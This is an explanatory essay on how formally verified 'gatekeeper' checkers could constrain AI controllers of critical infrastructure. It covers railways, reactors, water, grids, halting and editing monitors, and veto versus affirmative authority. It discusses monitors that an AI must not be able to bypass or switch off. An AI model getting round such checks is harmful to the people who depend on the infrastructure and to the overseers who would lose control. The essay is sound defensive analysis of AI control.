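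TiCoder, an earlier system, generates several programs from one request, looks for an input on which their outputs differ, and asks the user which output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share who judged AI-written code correctly rose from 40 to 84 per cent. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but the method would suit access rules. If a manager says that only maintenance staff can open a valve remotely, the system could ask whether this includes a contractor on call at night. It can raise this question only if some of its programs treat the contractor differently, so it would not ask about a misunderstanding that all the programs share.

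### When the emergency is not an attack

Suppose a storm brings down two power lines, and the remaining lines can't carry the load. Even if every firewall, login system and controller works exactly as specified, somebody still has to decide which district to cut off, and proving the software correct doesn't determine which one it should be. Grids have automatic relays that disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second, but they follow fixed local rules that don't set priorities between a hospital and a factory.

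Verified software weakens the argument that critical systems need an AI gatekeeper because people react too slowly. Ammann and Dalrymple feared attacks that move faster than control-room staff can respond, but an attack that fails at the firewall needs no response. The argument still applies to equipment faults, storms, and attackers who log in with a stolen password. Narrow permissions can limit the damage from a stolen password, but they can also stop an engineer from using an unusual remedy in an emergency.

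The choice between the two plans is partly about which to do first. An AI gatekeeper needs a checker that the AI can't bypass or switch off, and a verified kernel could keep the two separate. Verified firewalls would also make the gatekeeper safer, since an attacker could otherwise take over the checker instead of the AI. Starting with verified software therefore gives up little if people later decide to give an AI authority, and the software is still useful if they never do.

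Verified infrastructure helps only where operators install it. ARIA acknowledges that technical success alone won't improve security, and will judge teams partly on whether anyone is likely to use what they build. If a team has taken no steps towards use within a year of finishing, ARIA may transfer the commercial rights to someone else or require the team to release the code. Neither measure obliges a water company to replace a working system with a more secure one.

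## Which critical systems can be modelled well enough

Even a utility with fully verified software has to decide how much water to pump and which power lines to load. An AI could make these decisions under a gatekeeper only if engineers can model the equipment well enough, and the sceptics' objections are much stronger for some kinds of equipment than for others. A system is closed if engineers can list or bound all its relevant states, inputs and disturbances. No physical system is completely closed (an aircraft could crash into a pumping station, for example), so in practice a system has to be closed enough for people to rely on a proof about its model.

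### Five tests

Engineers can judge this by asking five questions:

- Can they list or bound the states that matter? A valve is open, shut or somewhere in between, but nobody has a reliable scale for how far a population trusts its health ministry.
- Do the disturbances have limits? A town can't draw more water than its pipes can carry, whereas a rumour can multiply demand for a medicine by an unknown amount.
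- Can sensors show the state while there is still time to respond?
- Does every action pass through the gatekeeper?
- Is there a safe condition to retreat to? A train can stop, but a hospital can't stop using electricity.

A gatekeeper can make up for slow or imprecise sensors by staying away from the limit. If *e* is the largest measurement error, *r* the fastest rate at which disturbances can push the system towards the limit, and *T* the delay between measurement and response, the margin has to be at least

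*e* + *r* × *T*.

Suppose the gauge on the water tank may be wrong by 3 units, demand lowers the level by at most 15 units an hour, and reading the gauge and starting the pump takes 20 minutes. The margin is then 3 + 15 × 1/3 = 8 units, which is small enough for a range 70 units wide. A system that changes faster, or whose sensors report later, needs a larger margin, which can take up its whole range.

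In 2024, Dalrymple listed seven criteria ARIA had for choosing applications, and two are close to the tests above. "Known in principle" means that the main difficulty isn't unsolved science or a lack of measurements. Ideally, the difficulty is that "there's just a lot of moving parts". "Predictable in principle" means that small differences in starting conditions don't lead to very different outcomes.

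The other five criteria mostly concern whether a demonstration would be practical and worthwhile. The problem should come in a range of sizes, there should be an existing method to compare with, and any bias in the data should be absent or covered by a plan for dealing with it. Unreliability should be the current barrier to using AI, and success should be worth billions of pounds. None of the seven criteria covers control over every action or a safe state to fall back to, although the programme's design separately calls for a backup controller. A medicine supply chain could meet all seven even though no single company controls it.

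The systems below run roughly from most to least closed:

| System | States and disturbances | Measured in time? | All actions controlled? | Safe condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network filter | Finite states; any message allowed | Yes | Yes, if there is no other way in | Block everything |
| Railway interlocking | Finite states; few kinds of fault | Nearly always | Mostly | Stop the trains |
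| Reactor shutdown logic | A few readings and limits | Yes | Yes | Shut down and keep cooling |
| Water supply | Levels have bounds; leaks and bursts are uncertain | Partly | Partly | Stored water, for some hours |
| Grid dispatch | Known equations; many combinations of faults | Mostly | Partly | Cut off some customers |
| Medicine supply | Own stock is known; supplier failures are hard to bound | Partly | No | Reserve stock, for some weeks |
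| Epidemic response | Behaviour and mutations are hard to bound | Late | No | None without serious cost |

### Network filters and access rules

A model of a network filter contains the filter's rules and the fields of a message header, usually two addresses, two port numbers and a protocol. These fields take 104 bits, so there are about 2 × 10³¹ headers, but a solver can cover them all by working with ranges. Suppose the first rule lets addresses 10 to 20 reach a pump, and the second blocks every address above 14. If the filter applies the first rule that matches, addresses 15 to 20 can still reach the pump. The solver finds this mistake by looking for an allowed address above 14.

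The model leaves out who is really using an address and whether a permitted command is sensible. Amazon Web Services already uses a tool called Zelkova to check its customers' access policies with this kind of reasoning. Dalrymple's 2024 call described verified software as highly suitable for a simplified gatekeeper but excluded it from the competition because AI researchers already thought it possible and valuable.

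### Railway interlocking

Railway interlockings are among the oldest gatekeepers in wide use. A signaller requests a route for a train, and the interlocking clears the signal only if the track is free, the points are locked in position and no conflicting route is set. The safety rules would be the same if the request came from a timetable program or an AI.

A railway signalling model contains track sections, points, signals and routes. A small station with 10 track sections, 5 sets of points and 8 signals, each with two possible states, has 2²³ combinations, or about 8.4 million, and a computer can check them all. For a large station, engineers instead prove that the system starts safe and that no step can make it unsafe.

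This kind of proof can find mistakes that tests easily miss. Suppose routes A and B cross, and the program sets each route if the other was not set in the previous computing cycle. This works when the requests arrive in different cycles. But if they arrive in the same cycle, both checks pass and the program sets both routes. The proof fails at this step, and engineers can fix the rule by always handling A first.

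Railways are closed enough to model well because engineers made them so. In a traditional track circuit, a current runs through the rails to a relay, and a train's wheels short-circuit it before it gets there. A broken wire also keeps the current from reaching the relay, so the section appears occupied and trains stop. Most faults have this same safe effect, but rust or crushed leaves can insulate the wheels from the rails, so that the system fails to detect a train.

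The model also leaves out broken points, bad wiring and drivers who pass red signals. A proof about the signalling logic would not have prevented the 1988 collision at Clapham Junction in London, which killed 35 people after a loose wire kept a signal from turning red behind a stationary train.

Railways already use verified controls widely. The Paris transport operator RATP began using formal methods when it introduced computers into its safety-critical equipment (Bonvoisin, *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP*, 2017). The European standard for railway software now recommends such methods for the most critical functions, according to *Software is infrastructure* (2025). That review also cites a European project that forecast savings of about five times the cost.

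### What engineers proved about Paris line 14

Line 14 of the Paris Métro has run without drivers since October 1998. Matra Transport International built the line's control system and wrote the safety-critical software with the B method. Engineers using B first describe what the software must do, using sets and logic. They then rewrite this description in steps until it is detailed enough to translate into ordinary code. At each step, the Atelier B tool generates proof obligations, which are statements that must be true for the new version to satisfy the old one.

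A simplified rule for keeping trains apart shows how this works. Let *limit* be the furthest point a train may reach and *rear* the back of the train ahead, both in metres along the line. The software must always maintain

*limit* + 50 ≤ *rear*.

Suppose *limit* is 900 and *rear* is 960. If the software moves the limit only to points that satisfy the inequality, the engineers can prove that this operation is safe. They can also prove that the inequality still holds when the train ahead moves forward. But if that train rolls back 20 metres, *rear* falls to 940, and the inequality fails because 900 + 50 is 950, which is more than 940. To complete the proof, the engineers must either assume that trains never roll back or widen the gap by the furthest a train can roll. They then write the assumption down, and inspectors can compare it with the brakes.

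The safety-critical part of line 14 came to about 115,000 lines of B and 86,000 lines of Ada code, according to slides from Atelier B (2001). The tool generated 27,800 proof obligations and proved most of them automatically. According to *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, people had to guide the other 8.1 per cent, about 2,250 proofs, which took 7.1 person-months. That is about 15 proofs per working day, not counting the much larger job of writing the models. Mentre (2014), in *Scalability of Formal Methods*, adds that engineers using B on such projects left no obligation unproved.

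The proofs cover only functions that matter for safety, so they don't guarantee that trains run on time. They also assume that the specification is right, that position sensors and brakes perform as described, and that the translation into machine code is correct. To detect hardware faults, Matra used a processor that attaches a check code to each value, so that a computing error shows up in the result. RATP also tested the system before opening the line.

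*Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (2020) reports that nobody found a bug in the proved software after the proof was complete, in testing or in service. Paris Metro Line 14 was still using version 1.0 in 2009. After the line's extension in 2024, CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) again called the software safe and reliable. CLEARSY employees wrote the 2020 paper, and the company sells Atelier B, so both accounts come from a source with an interest in the result. An RATP manager was slightly more reserved in 1998, when he called the software "almost perfect the first time".

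Even a perfect safety record on one line would be limited evidence. A line that runs 20 hours a day operates for about 180,000 hours in 25 years. If nothing dangerous happened in that time, engineers could be 95 per cent confident that the software causes danger less than once in about 60,000 hours, but the strictest railway safety level calls for less than one dangerous failure of a function in 100 million hours. A hundred lines with the same record would only tighten the bound to about one in 6 million hours. Most of the confidence therefore has to come from the proof and from engineers' knowledge of the equipment.

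The approach has spread beyond Paris. *Programming in B* (Leuschel, 2024) counts around 100 metro lines that use an Alstom control system with code generated by B. Siemens, which took over Matra's business, used B on New York's Canarsie line. *B in Large-Scale Projects*, by Siemens engineers, says that B costs less than conventional methods over the whole development process. None of these systems has a learned controller, but they show that companies can build and maintain formally verified control software for physical equipment on a commercial scale.

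### Reactor shutdown logic

A reactor's shutdown system has a much smaller job than its operators. It compares readings such as power, pressure and temperature with fixed limits, and shuts the reactor down if they go too far. Many designs have three separate channels, A, B and C, and act when at least two agree:

shut down = (A and B) or (A and C) or (B and C).

The three channels have only eight combinations to check. A single channel stuck at "safe" can't prevent a shutdown when the other two detect danger, and a single channel stuck at "danger" can't cause one alone.

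Ontario's Darlington nuclear plant has two independent shutdown systems. One drops rods into the reactor, and the other injects a liquid that absorbs neutrons. Around 1990, Canada's regulator withheld the plant's licence until the operator showed that the shutdown software matched a mathematical specification. Reviewers wrote the required behaviour and the program's actual behaviour as tables and compared them largely by hand, using a method that the computer scientist David Parnas helped develop.

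The logic doesn't cover whether the limits are right, which depends on separate calculations about fuel and coolant. It also doesn't cover what happens after shutdown. Radioactive decay keeps producing heat, at first about 6 or 7 per cent of full power, so the reactor needs cooling for a long time. At Fukushima in 2011 the operating reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake, as they should have. The tsunami then disabled their cooling, and three of them melted down.

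### Water supply

A water network model contains tank levels, pump speeds, pipe sizes and demand. Pipes and pumps limit how fast water can move, and storage gives operators time to correct mistakes. If a tank holds eight hours of supply, a gatekeeper that needs five minutes to check an action is fast enough.

Old water networks are harder to model than a tank. Companies may not know the condition of every buried pipe or the position of every valve, and a burst can drain water faster than any normal demand. If the guarantee covers water quality, the model must also include chemistry. Stopping all the pumps is safe only briefly, because low pressure can let contaminated water into the pipes and leaves firefighters without water.

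Water companies already have fixed safety rules, such as a float switch that stops a pump when a tank is full. These rules protect single pieces of equipment, without any proof about the network as a whole. ARIA has listed water and wastewater among its possible applications since 2024, but so far this is better evidence of interest than of feasibility. A single reservoir with good gauges probably passes the five tests, but a whole city's pipe network probably doesn't.

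### Grid dispatch

Dispatch means choosing how much each power station, battery or other source should produce, usually minutes or hours ahead. *Assured autonomy* (2025) argues that grids are already suited to guarantees because operators work with explicit rules: supply has to equal demand, lines and voltages have to stay within limits, and the grid has to remain stable after any credible failure. The equations for these rules are well known.

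The difficulty is the number of possible failures. If a grid has 1,000 major components, a verifier needs to check 1,000 cases to cover the loss of any one. Covering the loss of any two takes 499,500 cases, and any three about 166 million. At a hundredth of a second per case, these checks take 10 seconds, 83 minutes and 19 days respectively. More computers can shorten this, but somebody still has to decide which combinations are credible. On 9 August 2019, Britain's grid operator held reserves for a loss of 1,000 megawatts. After a lightning strike, a wind farm, a gas plant and many small generators dropped out. Their combined loss exceeded the reserves, and about 1.1 million customers lost power.

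Dispatch also has to be treated separately from frequency control, which is much faster. When generators producing a share *p* of the supply fail, the grid's frequency *f* starts to fall at about *f* × *p* / (2*H*) per second, where *H* is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning machines could replace their full output. With *f* = 50 hertz, *H* = 4 and a loss of 6 per cent, the frequency falls by 0.375 hertz a second. Without any response, it would take 3.2 seconds to reach 48.8 hertz, the level at which Britain starts cutting off customers automatically. A gatekeeper that takes a minute to check a dispatch plan could approve it before a fault, but fast local controls would have to deal with the fault itself.

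So far, AI in power grids mostly gives advice. GridOptions, one of the first AI tools in a grid control room, suggests ways to relieve overloaded lines while operators keep full control, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025). *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) describes agents that run simulations for grid engineers, and calls this a first step that still requires human oversight. Operators follow explicit rules, but neither tool uses formal proof to enforce them.

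### Medicine supply and epidemics

A model of a medicine supply chain contains stocks, orders, delivery times and expiry dates. Suppose a hospital uses up to 120 doses a week and the only factory that makes them can close for at most four weeks. If the hospital always keeps 480 doses in reserve, it can't run out. But if the factory can close for ten weeks and the doses expire after eight, no reserve is large enough. The guarantee depends on how long the factory can stay closed, and nobody can set a firm limit on that when the cause may be contamination, war or an export ban.

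Each company can measure its own stock but often not its suppliers' stock, and it can't stop other buyers from hoarding. A gatekeeper could still enforce narrower rules, such as never letting an ordering program plan for a reserve below 480 doses. No company is known to operate verified controls for a whole supply chain.

Epidemic response is even less of a closed system. A basic model divides people into those who can catch the disease, those who have it and those who have recovered. It leaves out most of what determines how they behave, and a new variant can change its main parameters. The data also arrive late. Suppose case counts describe infections from ten days ago. If infections double every five days, there are now four times as many, but if they double every two days, there are 32 times as many. A policy cautious enough for the higher number may be needlessly harsh for the lower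 one.

A health ministry can't route everyone's decisions through a checker, and closing schools and workplaces also does harm. Ammann accepts the limits of such models in the 2026 thesis. Its goal for epidemiology, climate and similar fields is models that people can audit and use in decisions, "not certified autonomy". Verification in these fields may mean checking that a model is consistent, which is much weaker than proving that a policy is safe.

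### What ARIA's first teams delivered

ARIA's first application phase was meant to prepare for this work. Dalrymple called for about ten teams to learn what customers needed, gather data or simulators, write test problems of increasing difficulty and draft models by hand. A smaller group would then have built products with the programme's tools. The most ambitious goal was for an operator to be using one in practice by 2028.

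SAILS, led by Dei Vilkinsons and Ciaran Morinan of the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people about medicine supply chains. The team also built mathematical models and a library of supply-chain processes, and chose the applications it found most promising. ARIA says the team is also working with industrial partners to test and scale its products. The interviews are good evidence of what companies want, but they can't establish that the models bound what really happens. That would require comparing the models with deliveries and shortages that the team hadn't used to build them.

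SAGEflex, a University of Oxford project, dealt with batteries, heat pumps and other small devices on the grid. Oxford engineers say companies have not adopted learning systems that coordinate such devices because these systems lack safety guarantees. The project aimed to create test problems and a software platform, and to extend the platform to ARIA's gatekeeper workflow. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* lists two main outputs: a method for coordinating devices, and a demonstration that AI data centres could help steady the grid's frequency by limiting their power use.

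Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn (2026) describe the coordination method in *GradMAP*. They simulated 1,000 devices on a standard test network and gave each device its own small neural network. During training, they used an accurate model of the power flows to penalise actions that pushed voltages out of range. In use, each neural network uses only information about its own device, local conditions and prices, and doesn't communicate with the others.

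On one test day, voltages were supposed to stay between 0.95 and 1.05 times their normal value. Adding the penalties lowered the highest voltage from 1.0862 to 1.0595 and raised the day's cost from $4,452 to $4,724, or about 6 per cent. Over 31 test days, the method cost about 12 per cent less than a simple baseline that left batteries idle and ran generators at full power. This is a useful engineering result but not a guarantee, because the voltage still exceeded the limit on the first test day described. Training on a good model makes violations smaller, and a gatekeeper would have to block the remaining ones.

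That gatekeeper would be awkward to add because, to check one device's action against the network's limits, a verifier needs to know roughly what the other 999 are doing. The method saves money and time by not collecting this information. University of Oxford (2025) reports that another Oxford team is developing guarantees for AI in business processes with probabilistic models. That work may help with uncertainty, but success in business processes would not show that the approach can handle grid physics.

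The first phase produced models, requirements and a promising controller. ARIA cancelled the second phase before any team had to run a certified controller on real equipment, so the projects don't show whether a grid or a supply chain is closed enough to be modelled adequately.

### Making a system more closed

Engineers can also change the system to fit the model. On line 14, doors along the platform edge keep passengers off the track, so the control software doesn't need to predict whether someone will jump or fall. Besides installing the doors, the operator has to make trains stop in exactly the right place and use only trains with the same door spacing.

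Fixed timetables limit when things can happen. Suppose a train takes six minutes to cross a single-track bridge and may arrive up to four minutes late. To ensure that no train waits, planners must reserve ten minutes for each. The bridge then carries six trains an hour, when it could carry ten if every train were punctual.

A limited interface can do the same for a power grid. Suppose a cable has room for 500 kilowatts from 1,000 homes. If each home may send out at most 0.5 kilowatts, the cable is safe even when they all do so at once, and nobody needs to measure them all. But a home with a 5-kilowatt battery can send out only a tenth of its power, even when its neighbours are sending nothing. An operator could raise the limits at quiet times, but would then need measurements and communication again.

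Such restrictions also reduce what an AI can contribute. Ordinary software is often already good enough for the systems where engineers can most easily prove an AI safe. For example, running a metro with fenced tracks and identical trains involves few decisions that need much intelligence, unlike running a grid full of wind farms and home batteries.

### What would settle the question for grids

Grid dispatch is the most important borderline case, and operators could test it without giving an AI any control. They could fix bounds on flows and voltages in advance, run a model alongside a real control room for a year, and count its misses. A year without a miss would support a claim of less than one miss in about 2,900 hours, if the hours were independent. Hours within the same storm are not independent, so the trial would need several grids, and the results from bad days would matter most.

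The bounds must also leave the AI enough freedom to act. Researchers could test this by replaying past days and having the verifier check the decisions operators made. If it certified most of them, or found alternatives that cost only a few per cent more, the mandate would be practical. If it rejected nearly every decision during storms, the AI would have no authority to act when its help was needed.

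A third trial would interrupt the verifier and the communication links on test equipment to see whether the fallback keeps the grid stable. According to CORDIS's *Accelerating trustworthy AI for Europe's energy transition*, the EU-funded AI-EFFECT project is building a European facility for testing AI in energy. The facility could host such trials. Whether modelling is good enough may well differ between systems in the same country. For example, it could be possible to model the dispatch of a few hundred large power stations with good sensors well enough, but not the control of millions of home devices.

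## Whether a gatekeeper should only refuse or also act

Even with a good enough model of a system, engineers still have to decide what the gatekeeper may do. A veto-only gatekeeper can block the AI's actions but can't replace them or start its own. A gatekeeper with affirmative authority can also run a pump or cut off a district without waiting for a human. This authority could let it save a grid in the seconds before an operator understands what is happening, but a broken sensor could also lead it to cause a blackout.

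### The case for refusal alone

A veto-only gatekeeper needs a simpler proof because its designers have to show only that it never lets a forbidden command through. They don't need a fallback controller or a proof that the fallback works from every state. An intruder also has less to misuse, since an intruder who takes it over can block good commands or let bad ones through but can't issue new ones.

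Gatekeepers that only refuse are also easier to combine. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Fred Schneider (2000) studies monitors that watch a program and halt it before it breaks a rule. Several monitors watching the same program enforce all their rules together, because halting the program earlier never breaks a rule of this kind. Gatekeepers that can also act may conflict. For example, one that protects water pressure could start a pump while another that protects water quality is trying to stop it.

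Refusal is enough for a railway interlocking. If it rejects a route, the signal stays red and the train stops. The passengers may be late, but they are safe while the signal stays red.

### Refusing is also an action

The water tank has no such resting state, because the town keeps drawing water. At level 25, the verifier refuses the AI's proposal to pump 5, and the outcome then depends on the pump.

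| Pump during the next hour | Lowest possible level | Highest possible level |
|---|---|---|
| 5, as the AI proposed | 15 | 25 |
| Off, after a refusal | 10 | 20 |
| 15, chosen by a fallback | 25 | 35 |

Since leaving the pump off is worse than pumping 5, engineers could instead make the pump keep its last setting after a refusal. If that setting was 10, the level stays at 20 or above for an hour but could fall to 15 in the next hour. A refusal always leaves the pump at some setting, so that setting needs checking like any other.

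A veto can still be safe if people arrive in time. With the pump off, the level falls by at most 15 units an hour, so from level *L* staff have at least

(*L* − 20) / 15 hours.

That is four hours at level 80 but 20 minutes at level 25. If staff need up to two hours to take over, the gatekeeper can require the AI to keep the level at 50 or above, which leaves the AI 40 of the original 70 units. On a grid, the same calculation can give a few seconds, and no operator can take over that fast.

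### Rules that a halting monitor can enforce

Computer scientists distinguish two kinds of rule, safety properties and liveness properties. A safety property, such as "the level never falls below 20", requires that nothing bad ever happens. Any violation occurs after a finite number of steps, and nothing that happens later can repair it. A liveness property, such as "a district that loses power eventually gets it back", requires that something good eventually happens. Every finite run of the system can still be continued in a way that satisfies it. However long an outage has lasted, for example, power could still return.

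Schneider proved that a monitor that can only halt a program enforces only safety properties. Such a monitor can observe what the program has done but not what it will do. If it let a violation pass because later steps might make up for it, the program might stop before taking them.

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) calls this monitor a truncation automaton. Given its current state and an attempted action, it either accepts the action and moves to a new state or halts the program. To enforce a rule that a pump must not start while its outlet valve is shut, the monitor needs only two states, "open" and "shut".

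| The AI attempts to | State before | Monitor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Start the pump | Open | Accepts |
| Stop the pump | Open | Accepts |
| Shut the valve | Open | Accepts and moves to "shut" |
| Start the pump | Shut | Halts the AI |

The equipment receives the first three commands and never the fourth.

A monitor that can only halt a program still can't enforce some safety properties. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property because nothing can undo the violation once the time has passed. But halting the program doesn't stop time from passing, so the wait can still exceed the limit. Similarly, halting the AI that controls the tank doesn't stop people from using water. For infrastructure, whether halting the AI stops the danger therefore matters more than whether the rule is a safety property.

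### What a monitor gains by editing

An edit automaton can suppress actions that a program attempts and insert others. Schneider thought it made no material difference whether a monitor halted a program or substituted an acceptable step. Ligatti and colleagues show that a monitor can enforce more rules if it can also hold actions back and release them later. They require that the monitor's output obey the rule and that a run that already obeys it pass through unchanged.

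Suppose a utility has a main controller and a backup whose settings must match. Command *m* changes the main controller and *b* makes the same change to the backup. A halting monitor can't enforce this rule. If it accepts *m*, the AI might crash before sending *b*, and if it halts the AI at *m*, it blocks a perfectly good change. An edit automaton can wait for both commands:

| The AI attempts | Monitor's response | Commands the equipment has received |
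|---|---|---|
| *m* | Holds it back | None |
| *b* | Inserts *m*, then *b* | *m*, *b* |
| *m* | Holds it back | *m*, *b* |
| Nothing, because it has crashed | None | *m*, *b* |

The settings match at the end even though the AI crashed halfway through its second change. The rule isn't a safety property, because *m* alone breaks it and *b* then repairs the violation.

Ligatti and colleagues prove that this technique works for a large class of rules, which they call renewal properties. Under these rules, an endless run is acceptable exactly when it passes through infinitely many acceptable stopping points. The monitor must also be able to decide whether any finite run is acceptable, and doing nothing must be allowed. The class contains every safety property, some liveness properties and some rules that are neither.

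A gatekeeper that can only refuse commands cannot enforce some rules that a grid operator might want, such as "every line taken out for maintenance eventually returns to service". If crews always take out the next line before they return the last one, all the lines are never in service at once. A gatekeeper that waited for that moment would hold back every command. The operator could instead set a deadline of eight hours, which turns the rule into a safety property, but somebody or something still has to return the line to service when the deadline passes.

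Holding actions back is also of little use in an emergency. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor can't hold back an action whose effect depends on when it happens. For example, a pump command that arrives an hour late may no longer prevent a shortage. A monitor also can't insert an action if it lacks the necessary keys. A gatekeeper that protects a tank or a grid therefore needs its own working credentials for the equipment, which gives attackers more reason to steal it.

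### A fighter jet that overrides its pilot

Before the US Air Force let software take control of the F-16, it tried six systems that only warned the pilot. An engineer on the programme told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the accident rate per flight hour hadn't changed. A warning can't save an unconscious pilot, and some pilots ignored the systems or switched them off because they warned too early.

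The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which rolls the aircraft level and pulls up, has done much better. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, perhaps because its count is older. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* reports that the Air Force once expected the system to save 10 lives over the F-16's remaining service life, which both pilot counts exceed.

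The evidence before deployment came from flight tests. Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights, with no failures. If those pull-ups were independent and resembled real emergencies, engineers could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 in 560 would fail. The tests provide less evidence about unwanted activations in ordinary flying. The only available figure is one pilot's recollection, in Fighter Sweep, of three such activations in 1,000 hours flown by a test squadron.

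That is weak evidence, but it suggests that an override can be worthwhile even when it is annoying. If 600 aircraft each flew 200 hours a year at that rate, they would have 360 unwanted pull-ups a year, many times the number of rescues. Pilots can cancel an unwanted pull-up, and it usually does little more than spoil a manoeuvre, but a gatekeeper that cut off a hospital 360 times a year would soon be removed.

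Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots and found that avoiding false alarms mattered most to their trust. The designers worked with a "nuisance budget", the time between when pilots stop objecting to a pull-up and the last moment it can still clear the ground. A grid gatekeeper would have a similar budget. If the last chance to prevent a blackout comes before operators would agree that there is an emergency, the budget is negative, and no setting will both prevent the blackout and satisfy the operators.

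The collision avoidance system depends on accurate data about the positions of the aircraft and the ground. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that in one F-16 crash in South Korea, a partial electrical failure soon after take-off disabled the navigation system and the collision avoidance. The pilot lost that protection when the failing instruments made it more useful.

Lyons and colleagues also warn that pilots may fly more aggressively if they believe the system will always save them. A water company could make the same mistake by keeping less water in reserve once it trusts its gatekeeper. The proof would remain valid, but the company would have less time to respond if the model was wrong.

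### A flight control system that acted on one sensor

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled at steep angles. Boeing therefore added the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed the nose too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. False readings from a single sensor on each aircraft triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

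The software worked as Boeing had specified it. A proof that it followed its specification would have been valid on both flights but would not have prevented either crash, because the specification relied on one sensor being right. Boeing also assumed that pilots would quickly recognise an unwanted activation and correct it. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption had left out the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off.

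MCAS moved the stabiliser by at most 2.5 degrees per activation, for no more than about ten seconds, but could activate again after the pilots corrected it. Limiting each action is therefore not enough without also limiting the combined effect of repeated actions.

Boeing's revised version of MCAS compares two sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once for each event, and it can't move the stabiliser further than pilots can counteract with the control column. The aircraft can now lose its protection when a sensor fails, but that is much less dangerous than MCAS pushing the nose down by mistake.

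### Relays that disconnect the wrong line

Power grids have used automatic protection for over a century. A relay measures current and voltage and opens a breaker when the readings indicate a fault. Engineers calculate its settings from a model of the grid and test the device, but they don't usually prove anything about how all the relays behave together.

According to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), nearly 10 per cent of protection system operations were wrong in the mid-2010s, falling to 7 or 8 per cent by the end of the decade. Most of these errors were relays disconnecting something unnecessarily, and only a few were failures to disconnect a real fault. Common causes include wrong settings or logic, broken relays and communication failures, so the failed assumption is often that someone set up the device correctly for the grid around it.

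A rate of 7 per cent is less bad than it sounds, because relays correctly do nothing nearly all the time. Suppose a gatekeeper decides once a minute whether to act, or about 526,000 times a year, on a grid that has ten real emergencies a year. If it acts correctly in every emergency and wrongly in one decision out of a million, it will make about one unwanted intervention every two years, and 5 per cent of its interventions will be wrong. It would therefore need to be almost perfect in ordinary conditions to do better than today's relays by this measure.

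The count also leaves out relays that do what their settings require and still make things worse. On 14 August 2003, a relay in Ohio disconnected an overloaded power line that had no short circuit, because the high current and low voltage fell within the relay's setting for a distant fault. The disconnection set off the fastest part of a blackout that affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

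### Granting less than full authority

The simplest way to give a gatekeeper limited power to act is to let it use only a fixed list of actions that engineers have checked in advance, rather than any command it can certify. The F-16 system's list contains one action. A grid gatekeeper's list might include discharging a particular battery or cutting off a particular factory that has agreed to it. The certificate for each action must specify the states in which it is safe, including what the gatekeeper has already done. For example, opening either of two parallel lines may be safe even though opening both would cut off a town. A list of 20 actions gives 8,000 possible sequences of three, so engineers may want to allow only one action at a time.

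Time limits reduce the damage if the AI fails after starting an action. Running the tank's pump at full power raises the level by at most 20 units an hour, so a one-hour limit is safe at any level up to 70, even if nothing else stops the pump. But ending an action can be as dangerous as starting it. If a battery is holding up the grid's frequency and its permission expires, the frequency may fall again, so the proof has to cover the moment of expiry. There must also be a limit on how often the action can be repeated, as MCAS showed.

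Limiting a gatekeeper to reversible actions is often less safe than it sounds. A breaker that opens in an instant may not be able to close again. On 28 September 2003, operators couldn't reconnect a Swiss power line because the voltages at its two ends were too far out of step. Within half an hour, nearly all of Italy had lost power. Harm may also remain after the equipment returns to its earlier state. Restoring power doesn't help a patient whose ventilator stopped an hour ago. An action should therefore count as reversible only if there is a certified way to undo it within a stated time and the harm in the meantime stays within limits.

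Human cancellation works for slow actions. If a gatekeeper starts filling a tank, staff have hours to notice and stop it. Cancelling a fast action can be dangerous. According to NLR, an early test team for the F-16 system let pilots override it at any time, then found that a 0.3-second override during a pull-up could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of altitude. The proof therefore has to cover a human cancelling at the worst moment. Pilots could also cancel MCAS in principle, by switching off the motor that moved the stabiliser. The Ethiopian crew did so but couldn't move the stabiliser back by hand.

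A short fixed list of actions with time limits is the best of these grants for emergencies that unfold in seconds, because engineers can check it in advance. Cancellation is more useful for water supply, where people have time to think.

### When doing nothing also does harm

Dalrymple's example of a limit on harm counts only new harm and ignores the harm an AI prevents. A gatekeeper that never acts therefore meets the limit automatically, however many people it could have saved.

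Suppose a storm has overloaded a line. If the gatekeeper does nothing, there is a 30 per cent chance that the whole grid fails and people come to harm. If it cuts off one district, the grid survives, but there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody in that district comes to harm. In 70 per cent of cases the grid would have survived anyway, so the harm is new. Its probability is

0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007,

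which is 70 times the limit of 1 in 10,000. The rule forbids an action that would reduce the chance of harm from 30 per cent to 1 per cent.

The obvious remedy is to compare the total harm from acting and from waiting, but this requires more information from the model. A cautious model gives only an upper limit on the harm from each choice. To prove that acting is better, the verifier also needs a lower limit on the harm from waiting. If engineers know only that the chance of a grid failure is between 0.5 and 30 per cent, cutting off the district might be the worse choice. A model that exaggerates dangers is therefore safe to use when the gatekeeper can only refuse, but it can justify needless action when the gatekeeper can also act.

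This comparison is unnecessary when some action meets the specification. At level 25, pumping 15 keeps the tank within its limits whatever the demand, so the gatekeeper can choose it without working out how bad it would be to leave the pump off. A mandate could require the gatekeeper to choose such an action whenever one exists, and allow it to weigh one harm against another only when none does. At first, operators could reserve the weighing of harms for themselves, at least where they have time to do it.

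### Evidence for widening a mandate

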